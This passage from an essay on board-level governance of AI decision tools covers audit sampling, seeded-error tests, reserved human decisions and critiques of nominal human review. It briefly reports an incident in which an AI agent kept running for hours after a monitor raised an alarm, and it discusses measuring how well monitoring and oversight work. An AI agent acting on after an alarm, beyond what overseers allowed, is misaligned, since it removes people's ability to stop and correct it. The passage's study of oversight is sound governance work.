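where the reference comes from a method the organisation has already validated. If the tool proposes $1,000, the insurer's standard formula gives $800 and α is 0.75, the customer gets $950. The policy raises or lowers α as evidence about the AI changes, and a board could see its value at any time. In simulations and a replay of past financial markets, the policy did well when the AI's quality was uncertain or improving. When the AI was persistently poor, a simpler rule that moved straight back towards the reference did better. The paper didn't test the policy inside an organisation, where staff could still treat the blended figure as final.

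If a system acts before anyone approves, the board also needs to know how long people take to stop it. Pistillo and colleagues suggest adding up the time from the action to the alarm, from the alarm to human review, and from review to a fix. A report that measured only how quickly someone responded would have made one incident that OpenAI disclosed look well handled. A monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the agent's run continued for another two and a half hours.

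#### Redoing a sample of cases

Internal audit can choose cases at random and decide them again without seeing the tool's answer. The sample has to include cases that no person reviewed. If auditors redo 300 of the insurer's 4,000 automatic payments and find no errors, they can be fairly confident that the true error rate is below about 1%. At 15 minutes per case, the review takes 75 hours.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a related approach for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. It compares having people review only the cases an AI flags with having them also carry out ordinary reviews of unflagged cases. When the AI's chance of flagging a detectable error fell from 100% to 60%, the number of jurisdictions that met their target fell from 21 to 17 when people reviewed only flagged cases, and from 27 to 25 when they reviewed both kinds. In this simulation,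 reviewing unflagged cases made the result less dependent on the AI.

*From Process to Evidence* argues that statistical methods don't apply to documents written by AI, because each is a separate piece of writing and a judgement about one doesn't carry over to another. That is a good reason to read a legal brief before approving it, even if the last ten were sound. It is a weaker argument against sampling briefs to estimate how often they contain errors, and it hardly applies to sampling from thousands of similar insurance payments.

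#### Hearing from staff

A claims reviewer may know long before any auditor that nobody has time to read the files. If she has to report this through the executive who championed the tool, the directors may never hear it. She could instead write to internal audit, which would pass on her words to the board without her name.

A company could check that the channel works by sending test reports through it, as New York State's auditors did with the city's helpline. But a working channel still depends on someone noticing a problem, and newer reviewers may not. Internal audit should therefore also interview people who remember how the work used to be done.

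#### Decisions reserved for people

Pistillo and colleagues want frontier AI companies to disclose which decisions they will never delegate to AI. They suggest decisions such as approving a costly training run, releasing a model and weakening oversight of AI agents. They wrote for governments, but a board could adopt such a list. An insurer's list might include refusing a disability claim and raising the threshold for automatic payment.

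A list of reserved decisions only specifies who must sign off on them, so Pistillo and colleagues also propose planting flawed proposals from AI agents and measuring how many of those proposals people reject. They also propose reporting every case in which an agent made a reserved decision.

Planted proposals are harder to use at the top of an organisation, where there are fewer decisions. If a release committee receives four planted bad proposals in a year and misses two, its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. Management would also need consent from the people it reports to before deceiving them. A practice exercise on invented papers might be more acceptable, though everyone would know it was a test.

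### What the checks cost

A test with 200 planted errors takes reviewers about 17 hours at five minutes each. If internal audit needs half an hour to prepare each error, the total is about 117 hours, or nearly 25% of the time reviewers spend on real claims in three months. The insurer might reasonably test its phone claims once a year and its disability claims more often.

Checks also compete with ordinary work for staff time. At eight of the ten airports that GAO contacted for its 2016 report, TSA staff said it was sometimes difficult to complete the required training and still staff the checkpoints. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) describes an algorithm that works within a fixed budget by learning which tasks the AI handles badly and assigning more human checks to them. The paper tested the algorithm on synthetic data and one survey. A company using it would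 still need some random checks, because an AI can become unreliable at a task it used to do well.

Committees can run out of time too. Suppose a company has 40 high-risk systems, and each triggers re-approval five times a year. A committee that meets monthly for two hours would have about 17 cases per meeting and seven minutes for each. It would probably start approving whatever its staff recommended, much as the hiring manager approved the ranking. The company could let specialists handle routine updates and send the committee only changes that increase the AI's role. But those specialists would then decide what counts as an increase, so internal audit should check some of the cases they did not send to the committee.

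More data doesn't help if nobody uses it. The TSA required airports to send image-test results every month, but in fiscal year 2013 nearly 14% of airports sent none, partly because some new X-ray machines couldn't run the test. The agency also didn't analyse the results for national trends or track whether airports had followed the recommendations from its covert tests. It agreed to fix all three problems after GAO's 2016 report.

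Targets create a further problem. If the claims executive's bonus depends on the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, she has a reason to favour easy errors or let the test dates leak. A minimum override rate would be even easier to meet, since reviewers could change a few payments by a dollar. From fiscal year 2018, the TSA judged its regional and airport security managers partly on whether local test results were close to those of the headquarters teams. This rule rewards accurate scores rather than high ones, and an insurer could copy it by having an outside firm repeat some of internal audit's tests.

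### Can human review make things worse?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that most of the evidence contradicts their central assumption, that people can reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes. This objection applies to all this effort to improve human review. People defer to wrong advice and reject good advice. Explanations of the algorithm's output may make people trust it more even when it is wrong.

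Green argues that a promise of human review can then do harm. It reassures the public and lets an agency adopt a tool it would otherwise have to fix or abandon. It also shifts blame from the leaders who chose the tool to front-line staff who have little control over it. If an agency trusts an algorithm only because people will often override it, Green thinks the agency should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

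One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score has no purpose if it may only support a sentence the judge would have chosen anyway, and that a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them. The same dilemma applies to any tool a company describes as purely advisory.

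Seeded-error tests could make the blame problem worse. If an insurer learned that its reviewers missed 75% of the seeded errors, it might send them on a course, even though management gave them only five minutes for a job that used to take 15. A board should therefore receive the time per case and the number of cases per reviewer alongside the miss rate.

Human review sometimes works better than Green's general conclusion suggests. In one study Green mentions, child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, also found that workers and an algorithm complemented each other. It may have helped that the agency deliberately gave the algorithm only a family's history, while the workers also knew about the current concerns.

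*Humanwashing* (2026) describes a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, which found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced performance where the AI was better than people and improved it where it wasn't. A director could therefore ask what information a human reviewer has that the tool lacks. A claims reviewer who phones the customer has something to add, but one who reads only the tool's summary probably doesn't.

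Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm, with evidence that people can oversee it as planned and that it improves their decisions. The public would then have to review and approve that case before the agency could use the algorithm. A seeded-error test during a pilot could supply some of the evidence. Approval by a company's board is a weaker substitute for public approval, because the applicants and customers the algorithm affects don't elect the board.

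### Approving full automation openly

If reviewers add little and the tool does better alone, a board can approve full automation instead of keeping a nominal human check. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a theoretical reason this could be right. People often treat an AI's advice as independent evidence when it draws on information they already have, so they count that information twice. In the model, people who combined the information perfectly would always add something, but once the AI is good enough, double counting makes a person with AI help less accurate than the AI alone.

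The insurer can compare the costs of shorter and longer reviews. Suppose the tool is wrong in 480 of the 6,000 reviewed claims, and reviewers cost $50 an hour. Five-minute reviews catch 120 of the errors, and 15-minute reviews catch all 480. The table shows the cost of the reviewers' time plus the cost of the errors they miss.

| Average cost of a missed error | No review | Five-minute review | 15-minute review |
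|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $48,000 | $61,000 | $75,000 |
| $200 | $96,000 | $97,000 | $75,000 |
| $300 | $144,000 | $133,000 | $75,000 |

On these assumptions, the five-minute review is never the cheapest choice. It uses $208 of reviewers' time for each error it catches, compared with $156 for the longer review. The insurer should therefore use the longer review if a missed error costs more than about $156, and otherwise stop reviewing these claims.

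A short review can be worthwhile if the first few minutes find most of the errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on financial drafts, some of which contained one planted wrong figure. With one look-up the reviewer caught about a third of the errors, and with nine it caught them all, so the first look-up caught about three times as many errors as the average of the nine. The experiment did not test human reviewers, so the insurer would have to measure its own by planting errors and varying how much time they have.

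The law may rule out full automation by requiring a person to decide. The cost comparison also leaves out customers' losses and the value of having staff who can still settle a claim if the tool fails.

Where automation is lawful and cheaper, the committee's approval should state which claims it covers, what error rate the company accepts, who answers for mistakes and when the approval expires. Internal audit would keep redoing a random sample of those claims, and customers would need a quick way to reach a person. The insurer's reviewers could then do 2,000 careful reviews of disability claims in the 500 hours they now spend on quick checks.
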